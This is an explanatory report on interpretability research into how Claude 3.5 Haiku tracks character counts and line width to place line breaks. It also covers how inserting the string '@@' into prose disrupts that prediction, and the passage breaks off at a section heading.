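# Perceptual illusions in language models: text that misleads a model's internal character count

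## The line-breaking task and the terms needed to follow it

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, can continue a passage of wrapped prose and break each new line at about the width of the lines before it. Inserting the two characters `@@` into the passage can make the model stop predicting the line break, even when the line stays the same length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found this after working out much of how Haiku tracks its position in a line. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), calls such strings "visual illusions".

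A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. These pieces are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or symbols, and the model receives each one as an integer. The word "called" is a single token, and its number in the model's fixed vocabulary does not show that the word has six letters. The newline, the character that ends a line, is also a token, so breaking a line in the right place is an ordinary case of predicting the next token.

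### The task

Much of the text that models learn from has a fixed line width, including source code, email archives, chat logs, scanned articles and court rulings. To predict such text well, a model needs some other way to tell how much room is left on the line, because it has only the list of integers and can't see the margin as a person writing on a card can.

To study the skill under controlled conditions, Gurnee and colleagues removed every newline from a varied collection of prose, then put newlines back so that each line ended at the last word boundary within k characters. They did this for every multiple of 5 from 15 to 150. Their example is the Gettysburg Address at k = 40. The first line stops after "our", at 34 characters, because adding a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42. The second line ends with "continent," and is exactly 40 characters long.

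Three quantities describe any point in such a text. The character count, i, is the number of characters since the last newline, including the current token. The line width, k, is the maximum length that the document implies. The characters remaining are the difference, k − i. If the next word needs ℓ characters, counting the space before it and any punctuation attached to it, the rule is to break the line when

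ℓ > k − i.

The subtraction is simple, but the model receives none of the three numbers in it. Tokens don't come with lengths, so the model has to learn each token's length during training and then add the lengths up. The document doesn't include its line width, so the model has to infer it from where earlier lines ended. And ℓ is the length of a word that has not appeared yet, so the model needs a good guess at the word before it can tell whether it fits.

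Models learn something about the spelling of their tokens without explicit instruction. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) reports this in several models, some of them very small, and finds that one small model learned the characters in short tokens more accurately than those in long ones. Using such information to locate a place in a text is harder. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests character-level reasoning, includes a task in which the model must return the text at a given character offset in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best of eleven configurations of open-weight models got 6.75% right with four worked examples in the prompt, and most got none right. Line-breaking is less demanding because the count restarts at every newline, and models get a lot of practice at it from their training data.

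Haiku predicts newlines in the correct places with high probability at every width in the dataset by the third line, once it has two complete lines from which to infer the width. It would make some errors even with a perfect count, because it sometimes predicts the wrong next word. Training on text does not always produce this skill. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) ran a similar test on open-weight models with lines of up to 150 characters. Models in the older GPT-2 family predicted 12% to 20% of the newlines, compared with 71% to 78% for the Gemma-2 family.

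### The aluminum prompt

Many of the experiments on Haiku use one short passage about choosing a chemical element. Its last line stops just before the word "aluminum", and the correct continuation is a newline, which is easy to check by counting characters by hand.

| Text of the line | Characters | Next word, with its space | Total if the word had stayed on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| After gallium was ruled out due to melting point (plus a punctuation mark) | 49 | "the", 4 | 53 |
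| the engineers on the project chose the chemical | 47 | "element", 8 | 55 |
| element with atomic number 13, also called | 42 | "aluminum" and a full stop, 10 | 52 |

The paper gives the implied width as 50 characters. The line has used 42, so 8 remain. In an archival edition of the same paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) compare this passage with a version in which the atomic number is 50 and the missing word is "tin". "Tin" and its space take 4 characters, bringing the line to 46, so the word fits. "Aluminum" and its space take 9, bringing the line to 51, which is one too many, or 52 with the full stop.

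The passage alone does not establish a width of exactly 50. Each break sets a lower bound on the width, since the words on the line fit, and an upper bound, since the next word did not. The first break allows any width from 49 to 52, and the second does not narrow this range. At a width of 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would fit exactly. Fifty is the natural guess because it is the round number in the range. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how close the model comes to the best possible inference from such bounds.

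In this prompt, one or two characters decide whether the next word fits on the line, so a small shift in the model's estimate of the count or the width should show up in the prediction. The small margin also makes the prediction easier to disturb, and an effect measured here could well be smaller on a line where the next word overshoots by ten characters.

### The parts of the model

Haiku is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the token "called" in the aluminum prompt, this vector starts with information about the token itself. A few layers later it also contains an estimate that the line is about 42 characters long. The numbers the model computes at any stage are called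 its activations.

Attention heads move information from one token to another. At the current token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. The head's QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which tokens it attends to, and its OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what it copies from them. When the end of a line is near, for example, the QK circuits of certain heads in Haiku direct attention from the current token back to the previous newline, and their OV circuits pass on a signal that little room remains.

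A head's attention weights always add up to one, so any attention it gives to an inserted string is taken from other tokens. This matters for `@@` because the heads that count characters use the previous newline as an attention sink, meaning a token that a head attends to by default.

A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one recognizable property of the text. Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of ten million features, extracted automatically from Haiku, and found ten that track the position in a line. One of them responds when the character count is between about 35 and 55, and it is active at "called" in the aluminum prompt.

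A circuit is a set of components that researchers claim carry out a particular computation together. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) similarly defines a subcircuit as a part of the network's computational graph responsible for a specific behavior. The terms QK circuit and OV circuit use the word more narrowly, for the two halves of a single head. The proposed line-breaking circuit in Haiku includes heads that count characters, heads that measure earlier lines, heads that compare the two results, and later components that compare the room left with the length of the next word. A list like this is a hypothesis about the model, and researchers have a few standard ways of testing it.

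### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a quantity from a model's activations. In Haiku, a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning it accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the true count. This shows that the activations contain information about the count, but not that the model uses it, which is why Sinii and Balagansky describe their own probe results as correlational.

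Ablation goes further by removing part of a model and measuring the damage. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ablated Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model made by Meta. They deleted the three directions in layer 5 that carry most of the variation linked to the character count. The model's line breaks then fell much further from the right place at every width tested. Deleting three random directions had little or no effect. This comparison is essential because almost any damage to a network might make it worse at something. In Haiku, the equivalent ablation had a large effect only where the next token was a newline, as expected if the deleted directions served mainly to place line breaks.

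In patching, researchers replace part of a model's activations with activations from another input and watch how the output changes. At the end of the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the original count of 42 and added the average for some other count c:

patched activation = original activation − μ(42) + μ(c),

where μ(c) is the mean over all tokens in the dataset that stand c characters into a line. They did this in three neighboring early layers, adjusting the token before "called" to match. The text stayed the same, and the prediction of the newline changed with the substituted count. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same technique on a related task in a larger Llama model. Their prompts held two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and the start of a third. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first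 two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings were only 10 to 24 characters long. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length, so the closing marks must have carried the information about length.

The `@@` experiment changes the text without altering the model's internals. Its value as evidence depends on researchers using an account of the mechanism to predict an error on a new kind of input before they try it. If the error then appears, the result is a predicted failure.

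### What "illusion" means here

Haiku receives no image of the page, so the word "visual" applies only loosely. Gurnee and colleagues took it from human illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, in which arrows at the ends of a line change how long the line looks, but they claim no direct analogy with human vision. They suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the model misapplies something it has learned about a cue. Following that suggestion, this report's working definition of an illusion is a systematic misestimate caused by a cue that the system has learned to use elsewhere.

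For `@@`, the "elsewhere" is the git diff, a standard listing of the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, `@@` marks off the line numbers at the head of each block of changes, and it may make sense there to start counting from the marker instead of from the newline. The marker has no such role in ordinary prose. The definition also requires that the model misestimate the count. A line-breaking mistake caused by `@@` is not enough, because the model could hold the correct count and still fail to act on it.

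Random error differs from an illusion because it is present whether or not a passage contains `@@`. When the Anthropic researchers trained probes to predict the exact character count from Haiku's activations after layer 1, the probes had a root mean square error of about five characters. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of noise in the model's own representation. An illusion depends on the cue and should return whenever the cue does.

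Not every input that breaks a model counts as an illusion. A search program can try thousands of strings until one spoils the output, without anyone needing to know why that string worked. The researchers instead found `@@` by looking at what else the relevant attention heads do across a wide range of text. They noticed that some of these heads attend to `@@` in diffs, and only then put `@@` into prose. They later tested 180 two-character strings and found a few more that strongly disrupt the newline. Because those strings came from a sweep, each needs its own evidence that its effect comes from a learned use.

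The phrase "interpretability illusion" refers to a mistake by the researcher. Todd and colleagues cite earlier warnings that an accurate probe does not prove that a model uses the information, and that patching can produce illusory effects. One of these warnings comes from a 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on patching only some directions of the activations. Someone might patch a few directions in Haiku, see the newline disappear, and wrongly conclude that the model normally keeps its count there. This error would undermine the explanation of why `@@` works, but `@@` would still disrupt the line break.

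## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters and decides to break a line

Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features in a model raise or lower the activity of others on a single prompt. For the aluminum prompt, the graph shows Haiku estimating the character count and the line width from token lengths, then calculating how many characters remain, and finally checking whether the next word fits.

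Each graph describes only one prompt, so to see how each stage works in general, the researchers studied the same features, and the attention heads that feed them, across their whole collection of rewrapped prose. They had earlier tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not separated the line width from the character count, and they had not expected Haiku to store the width only at newline tokens.

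### Token lengths in the embeddings

A transformer first looks up each token's embedding, a vector learned during training that is the same wherever the token appears. To find out whether Haiku's embeddings contain information about token length, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all one-character tokens, then all two-character tokens, and so on up to 14 characters. The averages form a roughly circular pattern, with a smaller wave in a third direction. These three directions account for 70% of the variation among the averages.

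The first layer (layer 0) also has features that respond to short, medium or long words. The word lengths they respond to overlap, and some common tokens activate none of them. The researchers suspect that Haiku represents the lengths of those tokens partly through features specific to each token.

Other language models store token lengths too. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, trained a small neural network to predict a token's length from its embedding alone, then tested it on tokens it had not seen. With embeddings from LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model, the typical error was about 0.6 characters (mean squared error 0.35). With embeddings from Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method, it was about three characters (mean squared error 9.48).

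An embedding can encode a word's length without any training signal about spelling. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* points out that short words tend to be common function words such as "the", while long words are more often rarer words with specific meanings. A model that learns how a word is used therefore also learns something about its length. This correlation would give only a rough estimate, but training on fixed-width text presumably rewards learning lengths more exactly.

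### How the first layer counts

Haiku counts the characters in a line by adding up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline. Attention heads do most of this addition. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads affect the representation of the count about four times as much as the MLPs do, so they left the MLPs out of their account, which is therefore incomplete.

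Gurnee and colleagues explain the basic method with an imaginary counter made from a single head. By default, this head puts all its attention on the previous newline. Each token after the newline takes a fixed share of the attention, α, so after j tokens the newline has 1 − αj left. The head copies nothing from the newline. From every other token it copies a vector that always points in the same direction, v, and whose size is proportional to the token's length. If the token lengths are ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the output is

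α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ)v.

The sum in brackets is the character count. With α set to 0.05, a line of 8 tokens and 42 characters would leave the newline with 0.6 of the attention and produce an output of 2.1v. The counter works only because the newline marks the start of the line and receives the attention that doesn't go to the other tokens. It stops working after 20 tokens, when the newline has no attention left.

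The real counting heads also use the newline as an attention sink, but each one covers only part of a line. For the first s tokens of a line, a head attends to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. The values of s and r differ from head to head.

A head's attention to the newline therefore indicates roughly how long the line is. If all the attention is on the newline, the line is probably no more than s tokens long. If none of it is, the line is probably at least s + r tokens long. The OV circuit turns these two cases into estimates of the character count by assuming about four characters per token:

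- with full attention on the newline, about s × 4 characters
- with no attention on the newline, about (s + r) × 4 characters.

The OV circuit also raises the estimate when the tokens that the head attends to are longer than average and lowers it when they are shorter. When a fraction *a* of the attention is on the newline, the output is *a* times the newline's contribution plus (1 − *a*) times the average contribution of the other tokens.

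### One counting head, with numbers

Gurnee and colleagues describe one of these heads, L0H1 (layer 0, head 1), in detail. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over roughly the previous four to eight tokens.

While L0H1 attends to the newline, its output favors character counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. The newline has no width, so at this stage the line contains at most about three other tokens. Three tokens average about 15 characters in total and are unlikely to exceed 30.

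Once L0H1 has stopped attending to the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, based on about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, it favors counts from 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40. If they have five or more, it does the reverse.

The table below applies these rules to the last line of the aluminum prompt. It assumes that the words, the number and the comma are one token each, and that a word's token includes the space before it. The last two columns are derived from the rules, not measured in Haiku.

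| Token | Length | Character count | Where L0H1 attends | Counts it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 7 | the newline | 5 to 20 |
| with | 5 | 12 | the newline | 5 to 20 |
| atomic | 7 | 19 | the newline | 5 to 20 |
| number | 7 | 26 | the newline and recent tokens | a blend |
| 13 | 3 | 29 | the newline and recent tokens | a blend |
| , | 1 | 30 | the newline and recent tokens | a blend |
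| also | 5 | 35 | the newline and recent tokens | a blend |
| called | 7 | 42 | recent tokens | about 40, adjusted upward |

The adjustment at "called" is upward because six of the eight tokens have at least five characters, and the result is close to the true count of 42. The general formula would have started lower, at 32, because it uses four characters for each of the eight tokens. The median token has four characters and the mean is about 4.5, while the description of L0H1 uses about five. These formulas approximate what the heads do, and Haiku does not perform the multiplication as an exact step.

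L0H1 helps little on longer lines because its default estimate stays at 40 once its attention has left the newline, whether the line has 10 tokens or 25. Haiku combines heads with different values of s and r, so some heads' outputs keep changing as the line gets longer, even after L0H1's has stopped. Most of these heads also attend more to long tokens than to short ones, which gives them another way to account for length.

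### How the second layer improves the estimate

Five heads in layer 0 do most of the early counting. To measure their accuracy, Gurnee and colleagues summed the heads' outputs and compared the sum with 150 probes, one for each count from 1 to 150. They took the count whose probe responded most strongly as the heads' joint estimate, which had an R² of 0.93.

The counting heads in layer 1 similarly attend to tokens and use their lengths, but they can also draw on the estimates that layer 0 added to the residual stream. Including these heads, for a total of 11 across the two layers, raised R² to 0.97. The unexplained variation fell from 7% to 3%, so the typical error fell by about a third.

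Successive layers also sharpen the representation of the count. After layer 0, the probes for nearby counts point in similar directions, so adjacent counts are hard to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues found that probes trained after layers 1, 2 and 3 are progressively more distinct. A single head therefore has limited influence on the final estimate, although an error in layer 0 can carry over into layer 1, whose heads take the earlier estimate as input.

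### The count as a curved line

Haiku stores the character count along a twisting curve in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with a character count of 1, then over all tokens with a count of 2, and so on up to 150. The 150 averages lie in order along the curve, which looks like a helix when plotted in its three main directions. Six directions capture 95% of the variation, whereas the simplest way to store a count, moving further along a single direction with each character, would need only one. This curve is the count manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks simple up close, and here it is a line on which the character count gives the position.

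The ten features that track position in a line correspond to points along the curve. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. At "called" in the aluminum prompt, the feature for counts of 35 to 55 is active, and so is the one for roughly 45 to 65. The true count of 42 is slightly below the second range, but the edges of that range are approximate. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, so the representation is coarser toward the end of a long line.

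One dimension would not be enough, partly because the model has to tell a count of 42 from a count of 41, despite the noise in its activations, to decide whether a word fits. If this takes a separation of δ, a count of 150 on a straight line would be 150δ from the start. Transformers have difficulty with vectors that differ so much in size, and their normalization steps, which rescale vectors to a standard size, remove much of the difference.

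The other reason is that an attention head could not easily compare a one-dimensional count with a line width. Attention depends on a dot product, which multiplies matching entries in two vectors and adds up the results. If each vector had only one entry, the dot product would be the count times the width. With a count of 42, a width of 50 would give 2,100 and a width of 100 would give 4,200. The line with 58 characters left would score higher than the line with 8, and no particular score would indicate that a line was almost full.

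On a curve, a head can use rotation instead. As a simplified example, suppose that successive counts are 2 degrees apart on a circle and that line widths use the same positions. If a head rotates each count i forward by five places, its match with a width k is

cos(2° × (i + 5 − k)).

This is greatest when k = i + 5, that is, when exactly five characters remain. The same rotation works for lines of 50 and 120 characters, so the model doesn't have to learn each width separately.

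A flat circle would still give poor resolution, because points 2 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.9994, and identical points have a cosine of 1. With more dimensions, the curve can bend more sharply, which moves neighboring counts further apart without lengthening the vectors. At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction. That would use a lot of the residual stream, which has to hold everything else the model has computed about the text. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 120, so a small error would be as harmful as a large one.

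Representing the count in six dimensions is a compromise with a side effect. As two counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero, then rises again before fading. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing". They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its nearest neighbors and repels all the others. Ringing appears whenever many ordered points have to share a few dimensions, so it needs no explanation specific to language. Sinii and Balagansky also found counts represented along curves in several open-weight models, mostly in three dimensions and in somewhat later layers than in Haiku.

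### Evidence that Haiku uses the count

Haiku's predictions of newlines changed in both the ablation and patching tests, which suggests that the rest of the model uses the curve in the averages rather than ignoring it as a by-product.

Gurnee and colleagues ran two versions of the patching test, one with the whole average vector and one with only the part in the six main directions. The six-dimensional patch was enough to change where Haiku broke the line.

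If the directions that carry the count also carry other information, deleting them would do damage unrelated to counting. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it smaller here than usual. The count is active at most tokens, which leaves less room for other features to share its directions. The damage was also concentrated at newlines, which supports their view.

The ablation and patching tests show that Haiku uses a quantity stored in these six directions to place line breaks. The description of how individual heads produce that quantity, including the values of s and r, comes instead from the heads' attention patterns, weights and measured outputs. A test that disturbs the heads' attention would therefore add evidence about how they produce the count that the ablation and patching tests do not provide.

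### Measuring the line width

The character count is useful only if Haiku also has an estimate of the line width. Haiku gets this estimate from earlier lines and stores it at newline tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features there that respond to the length of the line that just ended. Like the character-count features, each covers a range of lengths, and together they cover all the widths in the dataset.

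The model measures a finished line in a similar way to counting the characters in an unfinished one, but it uses a partly different set of heads, probably because the current token is now a newline. A counting head that uses the newline as its attention sink could attend to the current token, which would give it no information about the line before. A line-width head has to skip the current newline and attend to the previous one.

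In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of these line-width heads across a much wider range of text. The head attends from one newline to an earlier one and computes the width with help from the counting heads in the previous layer. It also does two things unrelated to line breaks. When Haiku's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first. It also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

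To check that these were separate behaviors, Luger and colleagues compared the head's internal activations in the three situations and found three distinct clusters. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, they were surprised to find that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The head does play a role in line-breaking, but a study of only wrapped prose would have missed most of what it does.

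A document usually has several complete lines of slightly different lengths, and Haiku then somehow turns them into one estimate of the width. Gurnee and colleagues did not study this step, but they suggest that the model might take the longest line so far or use a moving average that gives more weight to recent lines.

The aluminum prompt does not help to decide whether the model takes the line width from the longest line or from an average. Its two complete lines have 49 and 47 characters. The longest line gives a width of 49, which leaves 7 characters after "called". An average would be between 47 and 49, which leaves 5 to 7. "Aluminum" needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, so it does not fit under either method, while "tin" needs 5 and fits under both.

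A passage with one unusual line would be more informative. If a paragraph ended with a line of only 12 characters, a model that used the longest line would be unaffected, while one that used a moving average might start to break lines too early. An overlong line, such as one with an unbroken web address, would have a lasting effect on the first model and a temporary effect on the second.

There is some evidence that Haiku estimates the document's width rather than only copying the length of the last line. Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond when a line has ended well short of that width, and that indicate how many characters it had left. To represent this unused space, the model needs an estimate of the width that is separate from the length of the line. The unused space helps the model predict the first word of the next line. If a line broke with 9 characters to spare, the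 next word must have been too long to fit.

### Comparing the count with the width

At each token, attention heads called boundary heads compare the current character count with the line width stored at the previous newline. Their QK circuits convert the current token's vector into a query and each earlier token's vector into a key, and a head attends more to a token whose key points in the same direction as the query.

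In the residual stream, the directions for the count and the width are only loosely related. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, peaks at about 0.25, when the count equals the width. After a boundary head's QK circuit transforms both, the similarity peaks close to 1, when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

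The QK circuit in effect rotates the curve for the count so that count i lines up with width i + ε, where ε is a small offset. When the line is ε characters short of the width, the query matches the key at the newline, so the head attends strongly to the newline.

A single boundary head can't precisely measure how many characters remain in a line. Its attention rises as the line approaches the head's preferred distance from the end and falls after passing it, so two different distances can produce the same response. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, one head responds much the same way with 5 characters remaining as with 17. A model that relied on this head alone could not determine whether a 10-character word would fit.

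Haiku solves this by using several boundary heads with different offsets. The researchers compared three heads in one layer:

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

Head 0's output barely changes between distances of 10 and 15 characters, but the outputs of heads 1 and 2 change more. Each head's output varies along almost a single direction. The sum of the three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. Haiku has similar groups of about three boundary heads in several layers. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there must be others.

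Two dimensions are enough to represent the number of characters remaining because its range is small. It matters only near the end of a line, while the character count has to cover 150 values. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for distances below 40 characters, and two directions captured 92% of the variation.

The researchers repeated the ablation and patching tests on these two directions. Deleting them had a large effect only at newlines. Patching in a different number of characters remaining at the end of the aluminum prompt raised or lowered the probability of a newline. Haiku therefore also uses the number of characters remaining. Researchers can change its decision by altering either the count in the early layers or the characters remaining in later ones.

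### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate features that respond to the space left on the line, whatever word comes next. The last stage combines this information with Haiku's prediction of the next word.

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the feature with the most influence on the output responds when the next word would make the line too long. Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature that detects the approaching end of the line. When both inputs are active, the first feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Haiku also has features that respond when the next word just fits and make a newline less likely.

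To study how the model makes this comparison, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from about 90% of the way through the network for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. The two quantities vary in directions that are almost at right angles. This makes the comparison easy, because each case can be plotted as a point with the space left on one axis and the length of the next word on the other. In the aluminum prompt, with an implied width of 50, the point for "aluminum" and its full stop is (8, 10), while in the other version the point for "tin" is (8, 5). A straight line through the points where the two numbers are equal separates the words that fit from those that don't.

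The equivalent of this line in the model's activations is a plane. The researchers found the plane from the averages, then used it to classify real tokens by whether a newline came next. It had an AUC of 0.91, which means that a random token followed by a newline would rank above a random token without one 91% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The errors come partly from reducing the activations to three dimensions and partly from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word.

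The plane describes the decision to break a line less completely than the rotation describes the boundary heads, because the analysis used only the length of the next token. A long word can consist of several tokens, and whether it fits on the line depends on their combined length. Gurnee and colleagues say another mechanism must handle these words, but they did not identify it.

The researchers also tested whether Haiku considers every plausible next word. Suppose a model gives "aluminum" a 60% probability and "tin" 40%, and only "tin" fits on the line. The model could move the whole 60% to the newline and leave "tin" at 40%. The researchers checked for this by comparing Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines. The predictions differed too much for Haiku to be simply transferring the probability of the long words. The mechanism they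 found depends mainly on the most likely next word, although some of its features also make long words less likely in general.

### The role of the newline in both measurements

Several steps in this process depend on newlines. A counting head uses the previous newline as the starting point for the current line. At the newline that ends a line, a line-width head uses the newline before it to measure the line's width. A boundary head then attends to a newline to read the width stored there.

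Heads find these newlines by matching queries with keys, and other tokens can match too. Gurnee and colleagues report that the boundary heads' method also works when lines end with double newlines or vertical bars. The line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied attends to digits and parts of words. If another string matches a head's query well enough, it can take attention away from the newline, and the measurement may then start from the wrong place.

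## How the string @@ draws attention away from the newline

Gurnee and colleagues found `@@` by checking how the attention heads that measure lines in prose behave in other kinds of text. In git diffs, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended to `@@` instead. The researchers then put `@@` into the aluminum prompt, where it doesn't mark anything.

### What @@ marks in a diff

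Git is a program that software developers use to record successive versions of their files. Each block of changes in a git diff is called a hunk and begins with a header line. The paper gives this example:

`@@-14,30 +31,24 @@ export interface ClaudeCodeIAppTheme {`

The numbers between the two markers show where the hunk belongs. According to the manual for GNU diff, which uses the same notation, each pair of numbers gives a starting line and a number of lines. This hunk therefore covers 30 lines of the old file, starting at line 14, and 24 lines of the new file, starting at line 31. The rest of the header is a line of code copied from the file. The header names the function that the hunk applies to, according to Git's *Generating patch text with -p*. By default, Git picks a line that begins with a letter, an underscore or a dollar sign (see Git's notes on custom headers).

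This default helps explain why it might be useful to restart a count at the marker. A line that begins with a letter has no indentation, so its first character is at the left margin of the original file. In the diff, 19 characters of markers, numbers and spaces come before it. The header is therefore 57 characters long, but the copied line of code has only 38.

Suppose a line-width head measures this header from the newline at its end. Measuring back to the previous newline gives 57, which is of little use for working out how long the lines in the programmer's file are. Measuring back to the second `@@` gives 39 (including the space after the marker), almost the true length of the code. Measuring back to the first `@@` would give nearly the same result as measuring to the previous newline, because that marker comes directly after the newline.

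This reasoning shows how attending to `@@` could help a model predict diffs. It doesn't establish that Haiku learned the behavior for this reason.

### Why the behavior could carry over to prose

The researchers could not be sure that a head that attends to `@@` in diffs would also attend to it in prose, because a head's behavior can have limits that are hard to foresee. For example, Luger and colleagues found a cutoff at 1986 in how a line-width head links the two parts of a year. They had not seen this cutoff in the head's attention patterns on ordinary text or in their analysis of individual examples.

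The model's structure gives a reason to expect heads in layer 0 to respond the same way in both kinds of text. Their inputs are token embeddings, which are the same wherever a token appears. Their attention can depend on which tokens are present and how far apart they are, but the embeddings don't encode whether `@@` belongs to a diff or to a paragraph about gallium.

Heads in later layers also read what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so their response to a token can depend on context. Luger and colleagues found a clear example in a head near the middle of Haiku. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" where an earlier head had added information about Zambia. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

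Whether `@@` draws attention away from the newline also depends on how well the two tokens compete. A head gives each token a score for how well its key matches the query, then converts the scores into weights. If only the newline and `@@` have significant scores, the share of attention that goes to `@@` is

exp(s@) / (exp(s@) + exp(sₙ)),

where s@ is the score of `@@` and sₙ is the score of the newline. Equal scores give each token half the attention. If `@@` scores 2 points higher, it gets 88%.

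A head can therefore follow the rule "attend to `@@` if there is one, otherwise to the newline" by giving `@@` a higher score. Luger and colleagues say that attention heads in general could follow priority rules like this, but they don't know how common such rules are. They studied one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal competition between several tokens.

The line-width head may attend to `@@` without measuring distance from it. The head also connects the parts of long words, a task unrelated to finding the start of a line. Luger and colleagues point out that a head's output can vary in many directions, so one head can pass on unrelated kinds of information that later components can tell apart. If attention to `@@` serves a separate purpose, it might weaken the head's normal signal without making the head measure from the wrong place.

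Attending to `@@` isn't among the three main behaviors that Luger and colleagues list for this head. The behavior might belong to other heads, or it might be too rare to stand out. Their method of comparing a head's internal activations could help show what the behavior is for. If the activations for newline-to-`@@` pairs clustered with those for newline-to-newline pairs, the head would probably be using `@@` as the start of a line.

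### What happened in the aluminum prompt

Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` at two positions in the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. Adding two characters to the first line would have lengthened it from 49 characters to 51, implying a width of at least 51. That would have left at least 9 characters after "called", enough for "aluminum" and the space before it, and a width of 52 or more would also have left room for the full stop. A missing newline would then no longer have been a clear mistake.

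The line length was unchanged, so a newline was still the right prediction, but `@@` disrupted that prediction. The heads' attention also changed as the researchers had predicted. In the original prompt, the heads attended from newline to newline, but with the altered prompt they also attended from a newline to `@@`.

For a newline to attend to `@@`, at least one of the two markers must have been in a finished line, where it could affect the measured line width. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and the aluminum prompt's only newlines are the ones that end its first two lines. The prompt stops at "called", before the newline that Haiku should predict. The other marker could have been in a finished line too, or in the last line, where it could affect the character count.

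Either a wrong width or a wrong count could make Haiku miss the line break. The following calculations are inferences from the published mechanism about what each error would look like, not measurements of Haiku.

### If the character count restarts

Suppose `@@` is in the last line of the aluminum prompt and ends at the 20th character. The true count at "called" is 42. If the count restarts after the marker, it is 22, and a line with a width of 50 seems to have 28 characters left instead of 8. "Aluminum" and its full stop need 10, so they seem to fit. The boundary heads then give little sign that the line is nearly full, so a newline becomes less likely.

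The size of the error depends on where the marker is:

| Where `@@` ends in the last line | Restarted count at "called" | Characters that seem to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Character 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Character 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Character 20 | 22 | 28 |
| Character 35 | 7 | 43 |

With the marker at the start of the line, "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit. But the probes' estimates are typically off by about five characters, so an error of two is small and the effect should be weak. It should get stronger as the marker moves to the right, then level off once the line seems to have plenty of room.

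If `@@` restarts the count and the passage continues on the same line, Haiku should predict a newline when the count since `@@` approaches 50, at about 70 characters in total. If `@@` only makes the count unreliable, there is no particular reason to expect a newline there.

Taking attention from the newline is not enough to restart the count. In the imaginary one-head counter described earlier, a line of 8 tokens and 42 characters leaves the newline with 0.6 of the attention and produces an output of 2.1v. If one of the 8 tokens is `@@` and it takes an extra 0.3 of the attention from the newline, it adds 0.3 × 2v = 0.6v to the output, because `@@` has two characters. The total is then 2.7v, the normal output for a line of 54 characters, so the count goes up.

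For this counter to restart at `@@`, the tokens before `@@` would have to stop contributing to the total, and `@@` itself would have to contribute nothing, like the newline.

The real head L0H1 could overestimate or underestimate the character count. At "called", it attends mostly to recent tokens, most of them long, so diverting attention to a token as short as `@@` would probably lower its estimate. Near the start of a line, L0H1 attends to the newline and favors low counts, so diverting attention to `@@` could raise the estimate.

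Gurnee and colleagues measured L0H1's average response to tokens of a given length, and its response to `@@` could be different. Whether Haiku's final count was too high or too low would also depend on which other counting heads `@@` drew away from the newline.

### If an earlier line seems too short

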